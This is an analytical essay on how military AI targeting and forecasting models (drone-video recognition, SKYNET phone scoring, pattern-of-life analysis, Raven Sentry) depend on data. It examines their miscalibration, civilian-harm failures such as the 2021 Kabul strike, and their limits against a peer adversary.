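The Air Force had known about the problem for years. It shelved one plan for a replacement in 2012, and a request to industry in 2020 led to no programme. According to Sandboxx's *Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper fleet has dwindled*, the Air Force later told the manufacturer, General Atomics, that it would buy no more Reapers, largely because they are slow, lack stealth and are vulnerable in contested airspace. General Atomics then closed the production line. Restarting it would take two to three years, according to a Congressional Research Service paper cited in *Heavy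 losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (Stassis, 2026).

By May 2026 the Air Force had about 135 Reapers, 54 short of its long-standing minimum of 189. Combat explains only part of the decline. According to The War Zone's *USAF Scrambling To Buy What Few MQ-9 Reapers It Can Find* (2026), the fleet had already shrunk from 231 to 165 in the year before October 2025, a drop far larger than Houthi attacks could explain.

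In the short term, the Air Force is trying to buy back existing Reapers. For the longer term, it opened a competition in July for a cheaper drone, the Massed Modular Aircraft, and announced on 3 September that it would speed up the programme. It expects to field at least 180 at about $10 million each, excluding sensors and weapons. The schedule reported in Breaking Defense's *After ‘concerning’ losses, Air Force pushes to replace Reaper faster* (2026) is a prototype within a year and large numbers in service within three. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), the Air Force is deliberately giving up some performance and survivability because it would rather have many aircraft that it can accept losing.

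That choice also affects the data. Much of a Reaper's cost is in its sensors. Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, who leads the Air Force's modernisation, wants a modular successor, which would let the Air Force leave out the most expensive sensors on flights into dangerous areas. Video of the best-defended places would then come from the most basic cameras, and a model trained on Reaper video would have to interpret different images. The new video may also be shorter. In April the Air Force asked industry for a cheap surveillance aircraft that could stay over its area for at least four hours, although it would prefer 20.

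### From continuous video to occasional pictures

Suppose a missile launcher drives out from under a bridge, stands in the open for 20 minutes and drives away. A drone overhead, filming at 30 frames a second, records

20 × 60 × 30 = 36,000 frames

If satellites pass overhead every 30 minutes, they can take at most one picture of the launcher during the 20 minutes it is exposed. The chance that a pass falls within that time is two in three. If cloud covers the area half the time, the chance of a usable photograph falls to one in three. A pass every 30 minutes is a generous assumption, because it requires a fleet of satellites in low orbit.

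The drone gives the detector many more chances to find the launcher, though not 36,000 times as much information, since most of its frames are nearly identical. A detector that finds the launcher in 60 percent of pictures would miss it in all of ten pictures about one time in 10,000, if the pictures differ enough for its errors to be independent. With the satellite and no cloud, the chance of finding it is 0.67 × 0.6, or about 40 percent. Real errors are less independent than this, because a camouflage net that hides the launcher in one frame probably hides it in the next.

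Linking one sighting to another suffers even more. An object that moves at speed v can be anywhere within a distance vt after a time t, so the number of similar objects that might be the right one is roughly

candidates = density × π × (vt)²

where density is the number of similar objects per unit of area. Roads and coastlines narrow the search, so this is an upper limit.

| Object | Time between pictures | Farthest it can have moved | Area to search |
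|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 60 km/h | 1/30 second | 0.56 metres | About 1 square metre |
| Car at 60 km/h | 30 minutes | 30 kilometres | About 2,800 square kilometres |
| Ship at 37 km/h | 30 minutes | 18.5 kilometres | About 1,100 square kilometres |
| Parked launcher | 30 minutes | 0 | The same spot |

Thousands of similar cars might be driving within 2,800 square kilometres, so a tracker that depends on overlapping boxes is useless there. The software would have to recognise the particular car, which is harder, and satellite photographs often lack the detail needed. A stretch of open sea, by contrast, may contain only a handful of ships. Pierson describes how China tracks vessels in the South China Sea by combining satellite pictures with coastal sensors and the position signals that ships broadcast, although a warship can switch its signal off. Losing continuous video is therefore most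 serious for the task that mattered most in counterinsurgency, following one car or person among many. It matters much less for ships, depots and airfields, which are among a peer's most important targets.

The main substitutes for drone video have different weaknesses:

- **Photographic satellites** are hard to shoot down, but cloud and darkness blind them. An enemy can also calculate when one will pass and keep its launchers under cover until then.
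- **Radar satellites** send out radio pulses and build a picture from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. The picture is grainy and has no colour, and a model that learned from ordinary video needs new training to use it. A moving car can also appear beside the road instead of on it, because the processing assumes that the scene is still.
- **Aircraft at long range** can stay outside the reach of many missiles and film for hours, but at a shallow angle. From 12 kilometres up and 12 kilometres away, a row of trees 10 metres tall hides 10 metres of ground behind it. From 100 kilometres away it hides about 83 metres, and with the same camera each pixel covers a strip of ground about six times as wide.

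Some aircraft also carry radar that follows moving vehicles over a wide area, but it shows them as dots and loses them when they stop. Staff can combine several of these sources, using a radar contact to decide where to point a satellite. The model then has to work with pictures from several sensors and angles, which the Air Force found to be a problem in a much simpler setting.

### The 2021 target-recognition test

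In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition model. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the model did well on data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. It was then tested on data from a different sensor, used to find several missiles from almost straight above. It was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was about 90 percent.

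The model's confidence worried Simpson more than its errors did. A well-calibrated model is right about 90 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence. An officer would expect 10 mistakes in 100 such answers, but a model like this one would make 75. Showing the officer only the most confident answers may not help, because the wrong answers are confident too.

The error also affects other software if that software uses the confidence score. A probability of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1 and a probability of 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3, so a program that combined this model's score with a radio intercept would overstate the odds that the target was real by a factor of 27.

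The change from a slanting to a vertical view closely resembles the change from drone video to satellite photographs. An enemy that shoots down drones therefore forces a similar change of viewpoint, which the test shows can make a model fail without any obvious warning. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, similarly explained in a 2020 report that models become brittle when their training images come mostly from one vantage point, and that the military often has many images of one kind and very few of any other.

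But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the angle. Simpson didn't say how many images were used or give an exact score for the first round. He also didn't mention jamming, decoys or an enemy trying to hide. The Air Force changed the conditions itself, and it could have made the same change with pictures from Afghanistan. The result is evidence about changes of viewpoint, whatever causes them, but we can learn little from it about how models perform against a peer's countermeasures.

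The test is also five years old. Pierson writes that newer general-purpose models transfer better between sensors and need fewer labelled examples. This is plausible, but she cites an essay and a Pentagon strategy, not measurements. She also says that targeting models need validation across sensors, conditions and time, because telling a T-72 tank from a T-90 takes far more detail than telling a tank from a truck.

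### Contested airspace is not closed airspace

The Air Force was still keeping up all 56 Reaper combat lines in May 2026, after losing more than 20 of the drones. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, called the Reaper the "most valuable player" of the war with Iran and by far the most widely used platform against more than 13,000 targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*. Because the Reaper has no crew aboard, commanders can send it into areas where they would not keep a piloted aircraft on watch. In *Reimagining the MQ-9 Reaper*, Stutzriem (2021) argued for keeping the aircraft partly because it freed more sophisticated ones for dangerous areas, but in 2026 the Air Force sent the Reaper into such areas.

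An enemy that can shoot back reduces the supply of drone video but does not end it. How long the supply lasts depends on the number of aircraft. At the loss rate of the first 40 days, the whole prewar fleet of 185 would have lasted about ten months, and Iran is much weaker than Russia or China. The video would also be a biased sample, because drones last longest where air defences are weakest. A new archive would probably contain few pictures of the best-defended places, which a targeting model would most need in its training data.

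Small drones can restore some of the close video. The US Army already uses drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) for surveillance and finding targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems Programs* (2026). *AeroVironment Secures $117M Army Contract for P550 Drones* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Army ordered 82 P550 reconnaissance drones for its battalions at a cost of $117.3 million. That is about $1.4 million per drone, less than a twentieth of the price of a Reaper. Ukraine's front-line units collect large amounts of video with drones that cost far less.

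However, small drones mostly watch the ground near the troops who launch them. They can help a model find a tank or a gun close to the front, but not follow a car through a city hundreds of kilometres behind the front. They also fly lower than a Reaper and film from different angles with different cameras, so a model trained on Reaper video would need new tests before anyone relied on it to analyse small-drone video.

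## Finding individuals by their pattern of life

Much of the drone surveillance in Iraq focused on individuals. US special operations forces were looking for members of armed networks, who dressed like the civilians around them and used the same kinds of phones. Their method needed a lot of data about individuals, and some of the people who know it best have argued that it would also work against Russia and China.

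### Task Force 714 and its cycle

Task Force 714, a counterterrorism force that General Stanley McChrystal took over in 2003, had prepared for rare, precise operations such as hostage rescues. Its main opponent from 2004, al-Qaeda in Iraq, was a network of cells with their own financiers, bomb workshops and media offices, and McChrystal concluded that the task force was losing. The task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, according to a Modern War Institute essay by Richard Shultz, a professor at Tufts University, and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command.

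To reach that pace, McChrystal put staff from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies into one organisation with the raiding teams. Shultz (2018) explains in *The Irreducible Minimum* that the task force concentrated on the network's mid-level commanders and managers, who were exposed because they had to travel and communicate to keep it running.

Faint and Harris (2012), in *F3EAD*, set out the six steps of the task force's cycle, though units often shortened or skipped some of them:

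1. Find. Analysts get a starting point, such as a name, a house or a phone number.
2. Fix. Aircraft and listening equipment establish where the target is and when a team could catch him there.
3. Finish. The team captures or kills him. An arrest for trial also counts, as does breaking up a courier network without violence.
4. Exploit. Specialists question prisoners and go through the phones, computers, papers and equipment from the site.
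5. Analyse. Analysts compare the new material with what they already have on file.
6. Disseminate. They pass the results to other units and agencies, which may then have a starting point of their own.

Michael Flynn, the task force's intelligence chief, co-wrote an account of the cycle. *Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008) explains that a drone's camera has too narrow a view to search a city, so the starting point usually came from an informer or an intercepted call. No source was enough by itself. An intercept could locate a phone without showing who was holding it, and video could follow a man without identifying him. An informer might know what the man intended but not where he was.

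The task force therefore kept its aircraft on a few targets for long periods. The best practice was to fly three patrols over one set of targets, each keeping an aircraft overhead around the clock. Analysts learned to recognise a man by his walk, his clothes, his companions and the way he parked. Following cars proved surprisingly important for working out how a network functioned, and was among the hardest things to do from the air. The search for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, took more than 600 hours of surveillance before an air strike killed him in 2006.

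Flynn and his co-authors call exploitation and analysis the main effort of the cycle. The task force normally preferred to capture people, because it could question prisoners and search an intact house. A captured phone held call logs, contacts and photographs, and every number in it was a possible lead. Matching a fingerprint on a bomb fragment to a stored scan could identify someone who had handled the bomb. Papers might show who had paid whom. Interrogators used all this in the next interview, and Flynn recalled that prisoners came to believe their questioners knew more about them than they knew about themselves.

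The cycle keeps itself going only if each raid leads, on average, to at least one more:

new raids per raid = usable leads from a raid × share of leads that end in a raid

In an invented example, each raid yields four leads and 30 percent of leads end in another raid, so each raid produces 1.2 new raids and the number of raids grows. A missile strike that leaves a burnt phone and no prisoner might yield one lead, and so 0.3 new raids, and the cycle dies out unless other sources restart it. The task force went from 18 raids a month to 300 in two years, which is growth of about 12 percent a month, although extra analysts, more aircraft and better cooperation between agencies must account for part of that.

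The raids' effect is harder to judge. Serious incidents in Iraq peaked at nearly 1,800 a week in the summer of 2007 and fell below 200 by the end of 2009. Shultz attributes the fall partly to the raids, but also to 30,000 extra US troops, a new counterinsurgency strategy and the Awakening, a movement of Sunni tribes that turned against al-Qaeda. His evidence that the raids broke up the networks comes mostly from the task force's own commanders, who cited prisoners and intercepts. Violence also kept rising for about a year after the raids reached 300 a month. McChrystal acknowledged that the task force never had a finite list of targets, so it couldn't calculate what share it had removed. In a comment under Faint and Harris's article, Keith Dear objected that because the cycle feeds itself, it keeps running even when it under-delivers.

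The task force's files record whom it chose to raid and what it found. A model trained on them could learn to imitate those choices, but the files contain no reliable measure of which choices helped.

### What the models take in and put out

Link analysis starts from records that connect two things, for example a call between two phones, a payment, or two men arrested in the same house. Software draws every person, phone or place as a point and every record as a line. It puts out a map of the network, a ranking of the points by importance and sometimes a guess at lines that are missing from the records. The simplest ranking counts how many lines each point has. Another common one, called betweenness, measures how often a point lies on the shortest route between two others:

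betweenness of a point = sum, over all pairs of other points, of (shortest routes through the point ÷ all shortest routes between the pair)

If a courier is the only connection between two cells of five people, the shortest route between any member of one cell and any member of the other runs through him. There are 25 such pairs, so he scores 25, even if he has only one contact in each cell. The score doesn't depend on why people spoke to each other, so a doctor or taxi driver who happened to connect the same two groups would also score 25.

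A pattern-of-life model takes in times and places, such as where a phone or car was at each hour over several weeks. It may forecast where someone will be tomorrow evening, or send an alert when he departs from his routine. Some models score how closely a person's habits resemble those of known fighters.

All of these need many days of observation. Suppose analysts watch a courtyard on n similar days and never see a child there. The highest daily chance of a child being present that still fits the observations, at 95 percent confidence, is

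p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That limit is about 10 percent after 30 days, 31 percent after eight days and 95 percent after one day, so one quiet day rules out almost nothing. The formula also assumes that tomorrow will resemble the days already watched.

The best public example of a model that scores people by their habits comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces June 2012 slides about an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers using Pakistani phone records. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), a summary of related slides, describes the program as combining analysis of location, timing, travel and pattern of life. The NSA had records of about 55 million phones, but only seven known couriers to train the model on. For each phone, it calculated 80 features, such as the number of different mobile-phone cells the phone had used.

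The analysts trained the model on six of the couriers and a set of ordinary phones, then tested whether it could pick out the seventh from a large random sample. They repeated this with each courier in turn. The better of their two methods was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. When they set it to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the other phones. They then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent.

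Both rates sound tiny, but 0.18 percent of 55 million is 99,000 phones, and 0.008 percent is 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 real couriers and the model found 500 of them, about one flagged phone in 200 would belong to a courier at the higher rate and one in ten at the lower. The estimates are also rough. In a sample of 100,000 phones, 0.008 percent is eight phones, and half of seven couriers is three or four people. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, drew attention to the seven cases in Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* The algorithm itself he considered a good one, according to SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*

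The NSA was encouraged that it was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones. But the owner of a monitored phone isn't necessarily a courier, and the model may partly have reproduced earlier suspicions. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan. The slides gave his number in a US terrorism database and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. A reporter who interviews militants travels much as their couriers do. The slides describe an experiment and don't show that the NSA or anyone else attacked a person because of a score.

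Modern War Institute reports that special operations teams asked Project Maven's engineers whether AI could learn to build a pattern of life for a location from video. The training data was stored in separate places, so the engineers mailed hard drives to units in the field to fill with data.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The method's best-documented failure happened in Afghanistan, where US forces had been using it for years. On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul airport, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and more than 100 Afghans. In the 36 hours before the US drone strike that followed, US forces received over 60 intelligence reports of further attacks, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie described what happened next in a briefing that U.S. Central Command (2021) published.

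As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound linked to the Afghan branch of ISIS when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. Two men got out and collected a bag. The drones followed the car for about eight hours as it picked up passengers, stopped at offices and took on a load that the watching team believed was explosives. At 4:51 p.m. it backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport. Two minutes later a missile hit it and killed ten civilians. Seven were children, the youngest two years old, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes*.

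The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and one of his stops was its office. A New York Times investigation found that he had been loading containers of water. His family said he regularly brought water home from work because their neighbourhood was short of it. Somebody who had watched him for two weeks might have seen him load water before.

McKenzie said, "We did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life." There were enough aircraft, since six Reapers were twice the number that Flynn and his co-authors recommended. But over eight hours, six aircraft provide at most 48 hours of video, all of the same day, compared with more than 600 hours in the search for Zarqawi. Stewart and Hinds (2023) make this point in *Algorithms of war*, for the International Committee of the Red Cross. A pattern of life takes as long to observe as people take to create it, so no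 software can speed it up. They add that older video of Kabul would not have helped, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people behaved. This distribution shift happened within a single city in two weeks.

The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) found no violation of the law of war. It blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the team suspected the car, each ordinary stop looked like part of a plot. CBS News reported that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time. The team was probably right to suspect the first compound, because according to McKenzie, rockets were launched from it at the airport less than a day later. The mistake was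 to infer from one visit and a very common type of car that the driver belonged to the group.

No public account attributes the choice of the car to an AI model, but a model working from the same video would have faced the same difficulty. One trained on data from Kabul in July would also have classified much of the activity in late August as abnormal. McKenzie argued against judging future strikes by this one, because there would normally be time to establish a pattern of life, but in a war against a peer that time would often be lacking.

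### Against an army in uniform

Task Force 714 could work as it did because the network was small enough to track person by person and its members used the same phone system as everyone else. US aircraft had time to watch them, and helicopters could land a team almost anywhere at night. A force fighting a regular army would lose most of these advantages, although part of the work would also be unnecessary.

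If each set of targets needs three patrols, the Air Force's 56 Reaper lines could cover 18 sets at once. A single brigade has several thousand soldiers, and if its supply officer dies, a trained deputy takes over. The useful targets in an army are its artillery batteries, headquarters, bridges and depots. After 2001, the US Army made the opposite change, from targeting units to targeting individuals. An article in Armchair General contrasts the hunt for an artillery group, which was armoured and hard to destroy, with the hunt for a terrorist leader, who was hard to find and easy to kill. It says the older targeting process, "decide, detect, deliver, assess", was too slow for individuals, so the Army adopted F3EAD. If a different enemy justified that change, a war between peers might justify returning to something closer to the older process.

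The war in Gaza shows that an army can compile a very long list of human targets even when its opponent is not a peer. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli armed forces, said in 2023 that intelligence staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but produced 100 a day with the help of AI during the fighting of 2021. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had scored most of Gaza's population on how likely each person was to belong to an armed group, and had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the magazine's sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, although a check of a sample had found about 10 percent of the names to be wrong, which would mean 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as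 a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is right, the number of targets rose because the army decided that junior members were worth attacking and used a score instead of weeks of surveillance. Hamas had no air force and could not stop Israel from watching people by drone for as long as it wanted, so the shortage of time was Israel's own choice.

A peer's air defences shorten the time aircraft can spend watching, but an enemy army needs less watching than insurgents do. Flynn and colleagues called insurgents "low-contrast" because they blend into civilian life, unlike airfields and warships. They noted that a massed enemy is easier to detect, so aircraft can spread out instead of concentrating on one place. A clear picture is enough to identify a rocket launcher as military, without tracking its crew's daily movements. The exceptions are targets that hide as insurgents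 do, such as a general working from an ordinary house or a missile crew that moves between barns.

Phone records are a larger loss. Professional armies have encrypted radios, field cables and messengers. They can order a unit to stop transmitting before an attack, or set up transmitters in an empty field to imitate a headquarters. A model like the NSA's would then receive either no data or data the enemy had faked. Link analysis is less affected, because signals staff have mapped armies since the First World War by noting which radio stations answer each other, even when they couldn't read the messages. Soldiers also break discipline. After a Ukrainian strike killed at least 89 Russian soldiers in a building in Makiivka on New Year's Day 2023, Russia's defence ministry blamed their use of mobile phones, though some Russian commentators thought it was shifting the blame from commanders. Whether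 or not phones led to that strike, a cluster of them in a barracks reveals a unit, and analysts can find it by counting phones, without modelling anyone's habits.

Without nightly raids, the cycle loses most of the material it ran on. Helicopters would rarely survive regular flights behind the lines of an army with working air defences, and the missiles that replace them can't bring back prisoners or phones. Troops at the front do capture people, vehicles and papers, sometimes in large quantities, but these mostly provide information about the units opposite them. A conscript's phone is more likely to lead to his family than to his brigade commander. Software that translates and searches captured documents would still be useful, because that task depends much less on the kind of war.

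In a war between peers, the law changes what a targeting model has to establish. Under the law of armed conflict, soldiers of an enemy army are generally lawful targets because of their status, even when they are asleep or driving a supply truck. The exceptions include medics, chaplains, and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. US forces sometimes treated members of insurgent groups as targetable by status too, but fighters wore no uniform, so analysts had to infer membership from behaviour, and much of pattern-of-life analysis served that purpose. Against a uniformed army, the main questions are whether an object is military and whether it is still there, and analysts cannot answer either from a score for suspicious habits. They still need to watch for civilians nearby, because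 an attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare them.

### The argument that the method carries over

General Clarke and Shultz argued the opposite in a 2020 webcast with Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Their argument, as Breaking Defense reported it, was roughly that Russia and China would rather not fight the United States openly, so they act through proxies, propaganda and forces that look civilian, which have to be found much as insurgents were. If open war does come, they argued, armies will have to fight through cities full of people with phones, and will leave digital traces there. In both cases, in their view, the side that combines many kinds of data fastest has an advantage, and special operations forces have practised this the longest.

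Bryan Clark gave the example of the South China Sea, where Chinese naval and coast guard ships share the water with fishing boats, some of which belong to a state-directed maritime militia. He said that telling the boats apart requires watching their pattern of life and understanding "what is their job on any particular day". A boat's radio transmissions, its home port and its crew's contacts could help a commander who wants to stop an incident without starting a war.

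This case resembles Iraq because the militia hides among civilians, and behaviour is one of the few ways to tell its boats from the others. US aircraft and satellites can watch them for months in peacetime. A mistake also does less harm than it did in Kabul if the response is a radio warning or a published photograph.

Very little of the old data would be useful, however. Patterns learned from cars in Baghdad or phones in Pakistan don't apply to trawlers, so the model would have to learn from new examples, and reliable ones are hard to get. Task Force 714 could check a suspicion by raiding a house and searching it. The US Navy can't board Chinese fishing boats and take the crew's phones, so analysts would have to label boats from photographs, ownership records and what the boats do in public. The right label may also change from day to day, since the same crew can fish on Monday and block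 a Philippine supply ship on Tuesday. It would therefore be better for the model to classify each boat's current activity than to give the boat a permanent label.

China can also influence the data. A captain can switch off his position signal or broadcast a false one, and the authorities can send ordinary fishermen along with the militia. In *AI and Irregular Warfare*, Egel, Robinson and colleagues (2019) expected AI to help in this sort of competition, including with patterns of life, but warned that the data may be scarce, denied or open to manipulation. They added that Western police forces were still struggling to predict behaviour with AI, despite having plentiful data and a well-understood problem. Clark told Breaking Defense that the software would find relationships as long as the data came in a format it could understand, a condition that does not cover whether the data is true.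 None of the three men offered a test in which a model built for counterinsurgency performed well against militia boats.

The best evidence in their favour for open war comes from Ukraine. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) examines the 18th Airborne Corps' work for Ukraine, whose artillery and rockets hit many of the targets that the corps helped to identify. King pairs this with the British Army's mass COVID testing in Liverpool in 2020, where soldiers used data to decide where to look for the virus. If one approach can serve both purposes, it is general enough to use against a different enemy. A former intelligence chief of the Joint Special Operations Command similarly claims in the Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin that the fundamental principles are the same across all intelligence work. Faint and Harris go further, claiming that a unit of any size, with any level of resources,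 can use F3EAD.

They are probably right about how to organise the work. Putting analysts beside the people who act on their findings, and comparing several sources before trusting one, makes sense against any opponent. But the 18th Airborne Corps was looking for Russian equipment and positions, and did not have to judge from a stranger's daily routine whether he was a fighter. Its staff already knew how to combine intelligence from many sources, but its image models weren't much use until they had new pictures of Russian vehicles.

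## Forecasting attacks from incident reports: the Afghan War Diary and Raven Sentry

A headquarters that cannot follow every fighter can still estimate where attacks are likely. It can do this with a long record of the dates and places of earlier attacks, without names or phone numbers. The war in Afghanistan produced such a record, and two forecasting models used it. Academics built one from leaked military reports, and intelligence staff in Kabul built the other for daily use.

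### The Afghan War Diary

In July 2010 WikiLeaks released the Afghan War Diary, about 77,000 US incident reports from Afghanistan covering 2004 to 2009. The incidents range from stop-and-search operations to full battles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer analysis predicted rises, ebbs in Afghanistan violence* (2012), a group of programmers met in New York that August, extracted the dates and locations, and mapped them that night. The map showed heavy violence near the Pakistani border and along the main highway, but not near the Iranian border. One of the programmers then joined a team of mathematicians and computer scientists who wanted to forecast the violence of 2010 from the earlier reports. Zammit-Mangion, Dewar and colleagues (2012) published the result in *Point process modelling of the Afghan War Diary*.

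Their model treats incidents as points scattered across a map and a calendar. Every place has a rate for every week. The rate sets how many incidents to expect there, while the exact time and spot of each one remain a matter of chance. Rates drift from week to week and can spread to neighbouring places. Cseke, Zammit-Mangion and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse Approximate Inference for Spatio-Temporal Point Process Models*, a follow-up by a team that included two of the same researchers, write the model as

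λ(s, t) = exp[x₁(t)φ₁(s) + x₂(t)φ₂(s) + … + xₙ(t)φₙ(s)]

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + ε(t)

The symbols mean the following:

- s is a location on the map, and t is a week.
- λ(s, t) is the rate, the expected number of incidents per unit of area and time at s in week t.
- n is the number of fixed points that the model places on the map.
- φⱼ(s) is a tent-shaped function that equals 1 at point j and falls to 0 at the neighbouring points, so that each point affects only its surroundings.
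- xⱼ(t) is the level of violence at point j in week t, on a logarithmic scale, and x(t) is the list of all n levels. The function exp turns levels into rates, which keeps the rates above zero.
- A is an n-by-n table of numbers. The number in row i and column j sets how much this week's level at point j adds to next week's level at point i. The diagonal numbers carry violence forward in the same place, and the others spread it.
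- ε(t) is a list of random shocks from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Q⁻¹. Larger numbers in Q mean smaller shocks.

If two neighbouring points have levels of 2 and 0, their rates are e² = 7.4 and e⁰ = 1. If each point keeps 90 percent of its own level and gains 10 percent of its neighbour's, the next week's levels are 1.8 and 0.2 before any shock. The rates are then 6.0 and 1.2, so some of the violence has moved to the second point. Applying the second equation repeatedly extends the forecast map into the following year, and different shocks give a range of possible outcomes.

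Mother Jones' *Afghan War Games* quotes the study's main example, Baghlan, a northern province where armed opposition groups caused 100 incidents in 2009. The model's median forecast for 2010 was 228 incidents, a rise of 128 percent, and the actual number was 222. The team took the actual figures from the Afghanistan NGO Safety Office, which tracked violence for aid organisations, so the test did not depend on the soldiers who had filed the original reports. The error of six is smaller than would be expected even from an accurate model, because a count that averages 228 typically varies by about 15 through chance alone.

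One province is weak evidence, however, because a much simpler rule can also come very close. Curtis, Ye and colleagues (2015) show in *A space–time analysis of the WikiLeaks Afghan War Diary* that attacks in Afghanistan kept returning to the same areas. In one of their areas, the yearly counts from 2004 to 2009 were 3, 12, 36, 141, 274 and 541. Assuming at the end of 2008 that the count would grow at the same rate as in the past year would have given a forecast of 532 for 2009, less than 2 percent too low. In two other areas, the same rule would have been 19 percent too low and 33 percent too high.

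The study's better evidence is that its forecasts correlated with the actual counts across 32 provinces. But a forecast that Helmand will stay violent and Bamiyan quiet would also correlate well, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much the model improves on a simple rule like the one above.

The result surprised the team because the model contained nothing about military plans or politics. Its forecast was also accurate in a year when President Obama sent 30,000 more troops. Guido Sanguinetti, the senior author, told the Los Angeles Times that the findings "seem to prove that the insurgency is self-sustaining" and that a large offensive doesn't disturb it. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the United States had already been sending reinforcements in 2009, so the growth in the data partly reflected a growing army. The new troops may also have suppressed attacks in some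 districts and provoked them in others, leaving the total near its trend.

The 2012 model's forecasts were too coarse to serve as warnings. Cseke and colleagues put its scale at around 100 kilometres, and its published test used yearly totals. An officer in Baghlan would have learned that attacks were likely to double, but not which road to avoid that night. The follow-up used a much finer map, with 9,398 points between 7 and 22 kilometres apart. Accounting for the spread of violence between points improved its forecasts for the following week in most weeks. The follow-up also identified the airports at Kandahar, Lashkar Gah and Tarin Kowt as places from which violence spread. This may partly reflect where reports were filed, because airbases attract attacks but also housed many of the people who filed the reports.

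### How Raven Sentry produced a warning

By late 2019 US forces were leaving Afghanistan, and intelligence staff were losing their informers and surveillance aircraft. They wanted software, which became Raven Sentry, to give at least 48 hours' notice of attacks on district and provincial centres, the seats of local government. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who took part in the project, describes it in *Raven Sentry*.

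The team briefly tried the military's classified incident database, but moving its contents to an unclassified network was too slow. The civilian engineers also lacked security clearance, and the staff wanted to share the results with Afghan officers. The team therefore used only unclassified material, so the model learned from attacks reported in the press instead of from soldiers' own reports.

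1. Analysts looked up past attacks in three unclassified databases.
2. For each attack, they went back several weeks and collected satellite images and social media posts about places connected with it, such as mosques, religious schools, meeting places and insurgent routes.
3. They broke the attack down into its parts, labelled them, and assigned each to a grid square one kilometre wide.
4. Engineers trained the model on these examples and then connected it to 17 commercial sources of geographical data, as well as news and social media. Satellite images proved more useful than social media posts, which were often imprecise.
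5. The model looked for anomalies. These could be movement along an old infiltration route, a gathering of officials that might attract an attack, or signs that civilians expected one, such as markets closing early.
6. Background conditions raised or lowered the risk. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4 degrees Celsius), less than 30 percent of the moon was lit, and it was not raining.
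7. When the combined risk crossed a threshold, the system issued a warning. This usually took several anomalies, often together with favourable background conditions.

A simple way to combine such signs is to multiply odds. In an invented example, the odds of an attack on a centre in any given week are 1 to 50. Early market closures are five times as common before an attack as at other times, movement on the infiltration route is four times as common, and dark, dry weather is twice as common. Together, the three signs raise the odds to 40 to 50, a probability of 44 percent. Without the weather, the probability is 29 percent. If the threshold for a warning is one in three, only the full combination triggers one. The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent, and they may not be, since people move around more in good weather.

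Analysts turned the output into weekly reports. They might warn, for example, that the provincial centre in Jalalabad was at risk between 1 and 12 July, and that an attack would kill 41 people, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 27 to 55. Staff then compared the warning with other intelligence. They chose to accept some false alarms, as doctors do in cancer screening.

### What the 70 percent leaves open

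During testing, the model responded to more than 41 attacks in five historically violent provinces, usually more than 48 hours ahead. In October 2020 the analysts judged that it was about 70 percent accurate, and it began to run full-time. *Raven Sentry* does not define accuracy, so the figure could mean several very different things.

The figure might be recall, the share of attacks that a warning preceded. That would mean warnings preceded about 29 of 41 attacks, and with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 82 percent. Recall also does not account for false alarms. If the system had issued 100 warnings to catch those 29 attacks, only 29 percent of them would have been right.

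If the 70 percent figure is precision, the share of warnings followed by an attack, the length of the warning period matters. Suppose insurgents attack a centre once every ten days on average, at random. Then 70 percent of all 12-day periods contain at least one attack, and warnings issued on random dates would match Raven Sentry. If they attack once every 100 days, only 11 percent of such periods contain an attack, and 70 percent would be an impressive result. High-profile attacks on any one centre probably happened closer to once every 100 days.

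The figure might also be the share of all judgements that were correct, including those for weeks without attacks. With 50 centres, 20 weeks and 41 attacks in separate centre-weeks, a system that never issued a warning would be right about 96 percent of the time, so 70 percent would be poor by that measure.

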